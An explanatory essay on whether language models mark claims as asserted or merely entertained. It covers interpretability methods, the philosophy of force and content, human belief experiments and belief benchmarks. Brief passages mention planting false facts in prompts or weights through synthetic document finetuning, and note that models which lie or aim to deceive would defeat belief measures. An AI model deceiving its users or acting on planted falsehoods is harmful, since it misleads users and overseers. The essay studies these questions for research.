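# Whether language models mark content as true or merely entertained

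## Asserted and entertained content, and how researchers read a model's internal state

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. In both the text it learns from and the text it later reads in conversations, some sentences are presented as true and others are not. Writers of encyclopedias and manuals present their claims as true. Novels, exam questions and court transcripts contain sentences of the same grammatical form that nobody presents as true, or that only a third party does. Philosophers, following the logician Gottlob Frege, distinguish a sentence's content from its force. Content is what the sentence says, which can be true or false whoever says it. Force is how a speaker puts that content forward, for example as an assertion, a supposition or a question. Content put forward as true is asserted content. Content that someone supposes, quotes, attributes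 to another person or tells as fiction is entertained content. Researchers have run a growing number of experiments on whether language models distinguish the two internally, and in what form, but the question is still open.

A single content in five settings shows how much a reader has to do.

| Text | What a competent reader does with "the cup is blue" | If the cup turns out to be red |
|---|---|---|
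| "The cup is blue." | Adds it to a picture of the world and acts on it | The speaker was wrong |
| "Suppose the cup is blue." | Works out what follows, then drops the assumption and keeps only the "if … then" | Nobody was wrong |
| "Anna believes the cup is blue." | Predicts what Anna will say and reach for, and leaves the real colour open | The sentence is still true, and Anna is wrong |
| The label read: "The cup is blue." | Keeps the exact wording and decides separately whether to trust the label | The report is accurate, and the label is wrong |
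| A story in which a giant drinks from a blue cup | Holds the colour fixed for the length of the story | The story is unaffected |

The words "cup" and "blue" mean the same thing in every row, but the frame changes. A frame is the context in which the content holds, such as reality, a hypothesis, Anna's belief, a label, or a tale. Frames can also nest. Someone who says "Anna believes the cup is blue" asserts something about Anna but nothing about the cup. A reader can't simply ignore unasserted content, because reasoning about a supposed or fictional blue cup requires treating it as blue within its frame.

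Correct answers alone do not show that a model distinguishes asserted from entertained content, so researchers also look at its internal state. If a model is told that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red, it could repeat whichever colour came last and be right half the time. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, shuffled the order of events to detect this. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.87 on their test of what a character believes, but its accuracy differed by 0.28 depending on whether the right colour came first or last.

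### What a model computes while it reads

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the activation, and updates that list through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, write the update for one layer as a sum:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

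Attention carries information from one token to another, so the activation at "blue" can reflect the earlier words "Anna believes". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's activation separately. Every layer adds to what is already there, and researchers call the result the residual stream, a shared memory that all layers read from and write to. After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

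In the models discussed here, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The cup is blue, or so Anna thinks", the model therefore computes its activations at "blue" before it processes "or so Anna thinks". If the model marks the content as Anna's, it must do so at a later token.

### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

These computations draw on the weights, which are numbers fixed by training that stay the same across conversations, and on the prompt, which is the text the model is currently processing. The two can disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of "The Argentina men's national football team are the world champions", which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final and false afterwards. A model trained between those dates has the old fact in its weights and can get the new one only from the prompt. But always preferring the prompt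 can also cause errors, because prompts can contain falsehoods, sometimes planted on purpose.

How a text vouches for a claim affects whether a model answers from the text or from memory. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models a false claim in two wordings, saying either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple. They then compared the models' scores for twelve colours as answers to what colour the grass is. Across such items, Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt in 90% of cases when the text was confident and in 14% when it reported a rumour. The claim was the same in both wordings, so the model must register something about how the text presents it. But a rumour is still a claim that somebody makes, and a model could discount weak sources without understanding supposition or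 fiction.

Researchers can also train a claim into a model's weights instead of putting it in the prompt. In synthetic document finetuning, they train the model further on generated articles and textbook passages written as though the claim were true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compare models that have learned a false fact this way with models that are only given it in the prompt. They say that a model "believes" a fact when it behaves as if it does. Other researchers tie the word to other tests, such as a classifier's output. Neither use implies a claim about a mind.

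### Linear probes

The commonest instrument for reading activations is the linear probe, a small classifier with the formula

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is an activation, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability.

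Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5, and "Paris is in France" produces the activation x = (1.2, 0.3, 0.4). Then w·x = 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.3. Adding b gives 1.8, and the sigmoid of 1.8 is 0.86, so p is 0.86. If "Paris is in Egypt" produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the sum with b is −1.1 and p is 0.25. Fitting a truth probe means choosing w and b so that p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The fitted w gives a truth direction in the space of activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), an early study of such directions, found that a simpler method works about as well on larger models. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones.

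The same probe also produces a number for "Suppose Paris is in Egypt", because it produces one for any three entries. If the activation is (0.7, 0.6, 0.4), p is 0.62. That could mean that the model treats the claim as neither true nor false, but it could equally mean that the word "suppose" shifted the activation for reasons unrelated to truth. A probe fitted on plain true and false statements has no third output for content that nobody has asserted, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from applying two-way probes to sentences with such content.

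As Barez and colleagues explain, high probe accuracy shows only that information is present in the activations. Later layers may never use that information, or the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise. To guard against this, researchers can train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. This check doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so researchers have to intervene in the model to test that.

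### Patching and ablation

Patching copies part of the activations from one run of a model into another run, to see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran a version with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved its activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding one from the Toronto run, and recorded how much more likely "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE".

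Three places in the prompt mattered: the city name, where the activation presumably encodes which city it is; the last token, where the model is already forming its answer; and the end of the statement, including its full stop. Since a full stop has no meaning related to cities, Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model stores a summary of the whole statement there, including whether it is true.

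Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it, so later experiments often copy only a few of its thousands of directions. Steele and colleagues describe the basic case. After the sentence about Anna's belief, the model has to give the colour she thinks the cup is, and it outputs "blue". The experimenters then copy a few directions from a parallel item about a red cup and leave the rest unchanged. The output becomes "red", so those directions carry the colour.

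Unlike patching, which replaces information, ablation removes it. To delete a probe's direction, w, from an activation, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along w. In the example above, w·x for "Paris is in France" was 2.3 and the squared length of w is 5.25, so they would subtract 2.3/5.25, or about 0.44, times w. The activation (1.2, 0.3, 0.4) becomes roughly (0.32, 0.74, 0.18), and w·x is now zero. After the same operation, this probe gives every statement, true or false, p = 0.38. If the model's own answers also get worse, it was using what lay along that direction. If they don't, researchers can conclude little, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

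Probes and interventions can give very different results, so relying on a probe alone can lead researchers to badly overestimate what a direction does. Shih and colleagues took a direction that separates confident from doubtful wording in prompts about US states and applied it to prompts about countries. It detected the difference almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Yet intervening along it at any single layer changed how often the model followed the prompt by at most 0.014, while changing the wording itself made a difference of 0.454. Intervening at only one layer at a time may explain part of this gap. When Shih and colleagues swapped values at eight layers in the colour task, along directions learned on that task, they reproduced 68% of the effect of wording in the same model.

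### Reading activations as words

Unlike a probe, a lens does not require researchers to choose a property in advance and label examples of it. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, as though the model had already finished, and produces a ranked list of words. Barez and colleagues describe how, in a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and climb to first place by the end. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. They often do not, and the list is then gibberish.

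The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), corrects for this. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation would alter the final-layer activations at the same token and later ones, then average that effect over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix, J, converts the layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates, so the unembedding matrix can be applied as usual. Averaging over many contexts picks out words that the activation tends to make the model output at some point, even if not immediately. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

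The lens is attractive for studying frames because it picks up such unspoken words. Gurnee and colleagues report that "fictional" appears while a trained model plays a character other than its usual one. Sutradhar and Roger use the lens to gauge how much a model rejects a planted claim, by measuring how strongly "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and similar words appear in the middle layers while the model works with the claim. Both uses are limited because the lens recovers only concepts that fit into a single token, and Barez and colleagues note that its output is noisy in early layers and reduces to the upcoming answer in late ones. A low reading for falsity words is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a model could represent a claim as false in a form that no single word expresses.

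### Four possible answers

An imagined patching experiment would distinguish the main possibilities. A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A second text is the same except that Anna believes the cup is green. The experimenter replaces the activation at "red" in the first text with the activation at "green" in the second, then asks the model for the cup's real colour.

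(a) The model might attach a tag to the content itself. The transplanted activation would then carry "green, according to Anna", and the model should not give green as the real colour. A probe on the colour word should distinguish asserted from entertained content, and should still do so when "believes" is replaced with "supposes" or "in the story". This would suit a lie detector best, because a claim's status could be read from the representation of the claim itself. But the tag cannot always be on the colour word. In "The cup is blue, or so Anna thinks", it cannot be on "blue" because the qualifier comes later, though it could still be on the full stop, where Marks and Tegmark found information about the whole statement.

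(b) The model might store content without a tag and use a separate selector to decide which frame to read when answering a question. The transplanted content would then carry no tag, and the model would answer "green". A different intervention, at the end of the question, should turn a query about reality into a query about Anna, changing the answer from red to blue without adding a new colour to the text. Steele and colleagues argue for this arrangement, calling the store a value slot and the selector a router. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), they extend the account to paintings, films, hypotheticals and reported speech. There they give each context a "tag", but unlike the tag in (a), it is located apart from the value it marks.

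Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the colour words alone, in one 7-billion-parameter model, and it distinguished belief clauses from reality clauses with an accuracy of 1.000. Under (b), one would instead expect a probe to find the frame at the question and not at the colour word. Their patching experiments nonetheless indicate that the slice holding the colour does not select the frame. Because a perfect probe score is compatible with both (a) and (b), only interventions can decide between them.

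(c) The model might have no mark of force, only a measure of how plausible or familiar a content is. Truth probes would then score sentences by how likely they are, whatever the frame. Patching could make the model more or less likely to call something true, but it could not switch the answer between Anna's colour and the real one, because a single scale of plausibility cannot represent two colours as each true in its own frame.

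Marks and Tegmark tested the simplest version of (c) by training probes to separate likely from unlikely text, then using them to sort true from false statements. This worked where truth and likelihood matched, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they didn't. For instance, after "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. So these models represented more than the probability of the next word. The test does not rule out subtler versions of (c), and Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot tell "true" from "commonly believed". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

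Training also gives a reason to expect a signal of this kind. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, because the truth or falsity of the earlier text helped predict what came next. A signal learned this way could depend as much on the surrounding sentences as on the sentence itself.

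(d) There might be no stable mark. A probe fitted on one wording would fail on the next, a slice that controls belief reports would have no effect on stories, and a model's verdicts would drift with irrelevant changes. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found such drift in 21 models. They placed a hundred statements about invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") before a true statement and asked whether the true statement was correct. The models often no longer accepted more than half of the truths they had accepted without the preamble. Statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, generally had less effect. That difference also fits (c), since the two kinds of preamble differ in familiarity, and a hundred lines of nonsense may simply push a model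 towards the option "neither true nor false".

Instability can also be partial. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, a direction learned from questions about materials accounted for 57% of the effect of confident wording on those questions, while a direction learned from questions about colour accounted for only 9%. But when the researchers inserted values measured on colour prompts along the materials direction, those values accounted for 68% of the effect. The model seems to encode something comparable in both tasks, but along different directions.

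More than one of the four answers could be true of the same model. A model could route between frames, as in (b), when the prompt spells them out, and fall back on plausibility, as in (c), for a bare claim without a frame. It could also have a selector that works for belief reports but fails for sarcasm or a long novel. An experiment on one kind of sentence, at one place in the model, can support one answer for that case without ruling out the others elsewhere.

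## What philosophers say separates asserting a thought from entertaining it

Logicians asked whether a mark of truth is part of a content or separate from it a century before anyone asked this about language models. Frege held that it is separate. Schmitz and Mras explain in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on force and content that he thought a person can do three things with a thought, his word for a content: grasp it, judge it to be true, and express that judgement in an assertion. A juror who hears "the defendant was at home" grasps the thought at once. She merely entertains it until she judges it true, which she may do only after a neighbour has testified. She asserts it when she tells the other jurors that the defendant was at home.

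Frege used a separate sign for this commitment. In his notation, a horizontal line in front of a formula only presents the content. The writer adds a vertical stroke, the judgement stroke, at the left end of that line to commit to the truth of the content. The stroke governs a whole formula and cannot appear inside one. A logician who writes it before "if it rains, the streets get wet" commits herself to the whole conditional, but not to the claim that it is raining.

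### Geach's argument from conditionals

Peter Geach, who took the point from Frege, gave the standard argument for this separation in 1965. It rests on a simple inference:

1. If it rains, the streets get wet.
2. It rains.
3. So the streets get wet.

Someone who puts forward the second line asserts that it rains, but someone who puts forward only the first does not. This difference must come from something other than the content of "it rains", which is the same in both lines. If the words meant "it rains, and I vouch for that" in the second line, they would mean something different after "if", where nobody vouches for them. The argument would then have the invalid form "if p then q; r; so q", but it is in fact valid.

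"Or" and "not" work the same way, since a person who says "it isn't raining" uses the content "it is raining" without asserting it. But someone who says "it rained and the streets got wet" seems to assert both halves. Schmitz and Mras report that Frege's followers still treat "and" like the other connectives. On their view, "and" joins two unasserted contents, and the speaker asserts the whole in a separate act. Fiction gives another kind of case, because an actor who shouts "the house is on fire" on stage asserts nothing.

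Geach's argument still allows a mark on asserted content, as long as the mark can be removed without changing the content. The content must stay the same so that a reasoner can recognise the second line as the condition in the first.

### Hanks and Recanati on cancelled force

Peter Hanks rejects the idea of a content without force. He starts from an old puzzle about why "Frank closed the door" is true or false when the list "Frank, closing, door" is neither. Hanks and Scott Soames both answer that somebody has to predicate something of Frank, namely closing the door. Soames thinks this act is neutral and that commitment comes later, as it does for Frege. In *Varieties of cancellation*, an abstract for a talk at the Collège de France, Hanks calls the idea of a neutral content that can be true or false incoherent. He argues that whatever is true or false must represent things as being a certain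 way, since otherwise it could not get them wrong. But to represent things as being a certain way is to take a stand on how they are, and assertion and judgement consist in taking such a stand.

If predicating always commits the speaker, "it rains" should commit her even after "if", but it doesn't. Hanks replies that "if" creates a context that cancels the commitment. The speaker still predicates, but in that context her act doesn't count as an assertion.

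Critics, among them Indrek Reiland and François Recanati, think this reply defeats the theory. Hanks needed force to turn the list into something true or false. If "if" removes the force, the words after it should become a mere list again, and the conditional should make no sense. If those words are still true or false without force, then force was never needed, and Frege was right. Hanks has since conceded that "cancellation" is a misleading word. He now says that nothing is missing after "if", because a conditional contains more than a plain sentence does. The act of predicating is the same in both, and only its surroundings differ. One might compare signing a contract with practising one's signature on scrap paper, where the hand makes the same movement but whether the signature is binding depends on the paper.

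Recanati's own solution, in *Force cancellation* (2019), uses a distinction from R. M. Hare to divide force into two parts, the form of a statement or order and the speaker's subscription to it. In "if it rains, the streets get wet", the second half has the form of a statement, and in "if it rains, close the door!" it has the form of an order, although the speaker has neither stated nor ordered anything outright. This form survives inside conditionals, and Recanati thinks it is enough to unify a content. The speaker withholds her subscription. An ironist also withholds subscription when she repeats somebody's boast to mock it. Hanks replies that if declarative sentences have any conventional link with assertion, something in a conditional must cancel that link.

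The concession brings Hanks closer to Frege. Both now hold that a supposed content and an asserted one are alike in themselves and differ only in what surrounds them. They still disagree about a content with nothing around it, which Hanks counts as already asserted and Frege gives no status until somebody judges it. *On Redrawing the Force-Content Distinction*, by Martin (2019), looks for a position between them, using Wittgenstein's suggestion that force and content are distinct without being separate ingredients.

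### Acceptance and pretence

Supposing can last for months, as when a barrister works on the basis that her client is innocent without believing it. Robert Stalnaker calls this acceptance in *Inquiry* (1984). To accept a content is to treat it as true for some purpose and ignore, for the time being, the possibility that it is false. Belief is one kind of acceptance, and assuming for the sake of argument is another. A person can reasonably accept one thing in court and its opposite at home, but holding contradictory beliefs is a fault in any setting. On this view, a belief differs from other kinds of acceptance because it has to fit with everything else the person believes and doesn't lapse when a particular task is over.

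Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000) starts from an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie in which young children pretended to fill two cups with tea. The experimenter turned one cup upside down and asked which cup was empty. The children pointed to the overturned cup, although both had been empty all along. They had evidently drawn a sensible conclusion from a premise they did not believe. Nichols and Stich explain this by proposing a separate store for pretended content, which they call the possible world box. Its contents have the same format as beliefs, and the same inference processes work on them, but they do not guide action in the way beliefs do. A child who pretends that the cup is full doesn't try to quench her thirst from it. On their account, pretence differs from belief in which store holds a sentence and how the rest of the mind uses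 that store, not in the sentence itself.

### Descartes, Spinoza and interrupted readers

The disagreement about the default has a much older form. Descartes held that a person first understands an idea and then accepts or rejects it. Spinoza held that understanding an idea includes accepting it, so rejecting it is always a later step. According to the programme of a 2021 symposium at the Collège de France, Geach used the name "Spinozist" for the thesis that a thought is an assertion unless it occurs as part of a larger thought.

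Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, found a way to test whether the mind works as Descartes or Spinoza thought. They compare the mind to a library that contains mostly nonfiction. In Descartes' version, the librarian puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else. In Spinoza's, the librarian tags only the novels. Once every book has been read and tagged, both librarians answer questions about their stock equally well. But if someone asks about a new novel before it has been read and tagged, the first librarian admits to not knowing what it is, while the second sees no tag and answers "nonfiction". The test is therefore to interrupt people before they have finished assessing a claim. If Spinoza was right, interruption should make people take false claims for true ones but not the reverse.

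In the first study, 35 students read sentences defining invented words, supposedly from the Hopi language, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Afterwards they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" In the second study, 20 women watched videos of men smiling and learned, before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was genuine or feigned. The interrupting task in this study was to judge whether a tone was high or low.

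| Share of items identified correctly | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, sentences labelled true | 55% | 58% |
| Study 1, sentences labelled false | 55% | 35% |
| Study 2, smiles labelled genuine | 60% | 65% |
| Study 2, smiles labelled feigned | 65% | 35% |

Interruption reduced accuracy only on the false items, as Spinoza's view predicts. Interrupted students might instead have lost track of the label and guessed "true", so in the first study Gilbert and colleagues also asked about sentences that the students had never seen. When students wrongly thought they knew the status of such a sentence, they called it false more often than true (8% of the time against 3%). They also didn't hesitate longer over false sentences that they misjudged after an interruption.

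These checks do not cover the second study, which recorded no response times and included no unseen faces in the test. Its interrupted participants correctly identified 65% of the genuine smiles but only 35% of the feigned ones. If they answered every time, they called 65% of smiles genuine whatever the label, so their answers showed no memory of it. A mind that stores everything as true would produce this pattern, but so would a person who has forgotten the label and tends to assume smiles are genuine. Gilbert and colleagues also found that knowing the label in advance made no difference, and concluded that people may be unable to adopt a sceptical attitude beforehand. That conclusion rests on 18 participants with usable data, each of whom saw only one interrupted face for each combination of label and order.

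Both studies concern claims labelled false rather than claims that a person merely entertains. The third study comes closer to testing the latter. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then had to speed-read more sentences about it without judging them. About ten seconds later, they had to say whether the same sentences were true. Students were more likely to call a false sentence true if they had already read it in this way.

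Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, studied how false statements affect decisions with consequences. Participants read two crime reports in which true statements were printed in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime look worse in one report and less serious in the other. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Yudkowsky (2007) reports the prison terms participants recommended in *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay reprinted on the site Read the Sequences. Participants with the extra task recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements made the crime look less serious, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. For participants without the task, the averages were 6.03 and 7.03 years.

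### Evidence against automatic belief

Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov challenged this reading in *Believe It or Not* (2005). A reader who learns that "the door is open" is false learns that the door is closed, but one who learns that "a twyrin is a doctor" is false has little to store except the original sentence and a label that she may lose. They found that interruption made people worse at remembering that a sentence was false only when its falsehood was uninformative, as in the twyrin example. In a second experiment, people recognised words that a sentence implied faster when they knew the sentence was true than when they knew it was false. Sentences of unknown status did not give the same advantage as true ones, though they should have if understanding a sentence included accepting it.

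Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann pointed out in 2009 that most of the support for Spinoza's view came from studies using made-up facts, which readers could not check. They reported that readers who knew something about a topic rejected false claims about it even when distracted.

In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) repeated the crime-report experiment with recorded voices. One speaker read the true statements and another the false ones, and participants knew which was which. Half of the 74 students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements swayed judgements about as much in students who only listened (an effect of 0.57 standard deviations) as in those who counted verbs (0.48). In a further experiment, with equal numbers of true and false statements, participants still leaned towards "true". The bias became much weaker when the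 researchers presented the statements as a list instead of a story.

This result fits neither account well. On Spinoza's account, as Gilbert and colleagues developed it, readers with enough time and attention should have been able to discard the false statements, but they did not. On Descartes's account, a clear label should have prevented the harm. The students may also have been influenced by details they did not believe, just as a horrible story about a stranger can leave people disliking him even after they learn it was invented. A prison sentence is a poor measure for distinguishing belief from that kind of influence.

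Eric Mandelbaum, in *Thinking Is Believing* (2014), defends a strong form of Spinoza's view, on which people believe whatever they think of as soon as they think of it, and rejecting it takes a separate, effortful act. His evidence goes beyond studies of interrupted readers and includes people who keep a flattering or unflattering belief about themselves after learning that the test results behind it were fabricated. But the strong form implausibly implies that a mathematician who assumes there is a largest prime number, in order to refute the claim, briefly believes it while knowing it is false. The evidence on people supports the weaker claim that readers tend to treat content as true, especially when they know little about the subject and have only the label to go on.

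### What would count as a belief in a language model

For language models, there is a prior question of whether they can commit to anything at all, and some philosophers deny that they can. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares three prompts. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a human reader, the first answer is a fact about the world, the second a fact about Tolkien's novels, and the third merely the next words of a rhyme. Shanahan argues that this difference does not exist for the bare model, because in every case it computes which words are likely to come next.

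Shanahan allows that it makes sense to ask whether the whole chatbot built around such a model has beliefs. He thinks a simple chatbot does not, because it cannot check its words against an outside reality or by any other test, such as agreement with other speakers. An internal signal that perfectly separated truths from falsehoods would not change his mind, because he thinks the ability to tell true from false includes investigating, asking other people and arguing with them.

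Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this argument confuses what a system is for with how it works. Natural selection favoured reproduction, not true belief, but people still track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might likewise come to represent which claims are true because that helps it predict. They would accept as a mark of truth an internal mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, if the tags help determine the output. They set four conditions for calling such a representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a different degree.

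Under the accuracy condition, the tag should be mostly right where the model can be expected to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer this to asking whether the model's beliefs are reasonable, partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable to believe after reading much of the internet. But accuracy on a test set is weak evidence. In their earlier work, probes that scored above 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A tag that tracked common belief instead of truth, which Marks and Tegmark could not rule out, would also pass almost any test built from uncontroversial facts.

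Coherence requires the tag to be consistent with logic and meaning. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag its negation as false, and it should tag "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. Researchers can check this even when nobody knows the answer. For example, a model shouldn't tag the number of stars in the Milky Way as both odd and even. Coherence alone is no more decisive than accuracy, because common beliefs are also roughly coherent.

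Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works on plants or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model that tracked truth in a hundred unrelated ways might in some sense have beliefs, but nobody could identify them. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction can differ between affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak evidence against uniformity.

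The condition of use requires the model to rely on the tag. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation functioned as a belief. Such tests are harder to design for belief than for grammar. A researcher who changes a noun from plural to singular knows that "are" should become "is", but how a changed belief should affect the output depends on the model's goal. A model that aimed to deceive would also use accurate beliefs.

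None of the four conditions deals with supposition. When a model reads "Suppose Paris is in Egypt", a tag that stays at "false" is accurate, but the model must still reason as though the claim were true. A tag that switches to "true" would help with that reasoning but violate the accuracy condition. To separate what it supposes from what it treats as true, the model would need something more, such as a second store of the kind Nichols and Stich propose or a record that the claim was introduced as a supposition. A model could also have a truth tag that meets all four conditions and still lose track of who said what.

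In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish believing from imagining by saying that a belief is defective whenever it is false. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, but she would make no mistake by imagining it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text therefore has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world. Its internal states are defective when they predict text badly, and a false but simpler picture might predict it better.

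Further training can change that. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true and can become beliefs. The same may hold for a model connected to a camera, or for one trained on text that its makers selected for being true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough. Oddly, two models with identical weights could therefore differ in whether they have beliefs, because only one model's makers chose its training text for its truth. No probe or patching experiment could detect this difference. Hofweber and colleagues also concede that raters reward answers they believe to be true, which are not always true.

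For models that do have beliefs, they propose a way to measure how strong those beliefs are. A researcher asks "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probabilities of all answers that amount to yes, does the same for no, and ignores everything else:

credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose a model is asked whether p, and gives a total probability of 0.6 to ways of saying yes, 0.2 to ways of saying no and 0.2 to evasions. Leaving out the evasions, its credence in p is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Its credence in not-p should then be 0.25 if it is coherent, but suppose it is 0.45. The usual penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. With credences of 0.75 and 0.45, the total penalty is 0.265 if p is true and 0.865 if p is false. With 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1, it would be 0.245 or 0.845. The coherent pair has a lower penalty in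 both cases, so a model that aims at truth ought to be coherent. The argument doesn't apply to a model that aims only to reproduce text full of contradictions.

The formula measures what a model is disposed to say when asked. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail for a model that lies. Fiction poses a similar problem. A model halfway through a Tolkien story may well answer yes when asked whether Frodo lives in the Shire, and the result would not show whether the model believes this or accepts it for the sake of the story.

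### Characters and assertions

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions picks an object at the start, but a chatbot need not have picked one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, then has the chatbot generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. Those answers were consistent with a range of possible characters, who had different objects in mind.

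On this view, when a chatbot says something false in the role of a liar, the character lies and the model produces a plausible line for the character. A mark of truth that appears only while the model plays one character would show what that character holds true. The model's own mark would have to remain when the character changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines this with truth probes.

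Models may be unable to make assertions at all, even if their output has meaning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that models use words meaningfully even if they have no mental states, because they draw on a language that already exists. He leaves open whether they assert anything with those words. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in *AI Assertion*, argue that an assertion must have the function of describing how things are, and that others must be able to hold the speaker to account for it. They think that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and that a model trained further to give correct answers may meet it but still fails the second, since people cannot sanction a chatbot the way they sanction an unreliable colleague.

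Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think the arguments on both sides are too strong to dismiss. They compare chatbots with young children, who say true and false things before they fully understand what it means to be answerable for them, and call what both produce proto-assertion. Researchers have also tried a classic test of assertion on models, using G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The sentence could well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Butlin and Viebahn hold that no discovery about a model's activations could settle by itself whether the model makes assertions, because being answerable for a claim depends on how other people can treat the speaker.

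## How models respond to asserted, attributed and supposed claims

Whether or not models can assert anything, they constantly process what people assert, believe and take for granted. Researchers can study this from the outside by changing how a prompt presents a claim and recording how the answers change. If models have an internal mark of force, it would have to explain the results.

### Questions about what the user believes

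*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). In one of its tasks, a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes", whether or not X is true, because the user has just stated that belief. In another task, the same statement is followed by the question "Is it true that X?", and the right answer depends on whether X is true.

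James Zou, who led the research, gives an everyday example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT replies that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering "10%".

According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the published version, researchers tested 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onwards were right about 91% of the time when asked whether a statement was true, but were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that X"), the corresponding drop in accuracy was only 1.6%. The original scores are now dated, but this contrast still matters because a model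 that could not distinguish beliefs from facts should have done badly on other people's beliefs too.

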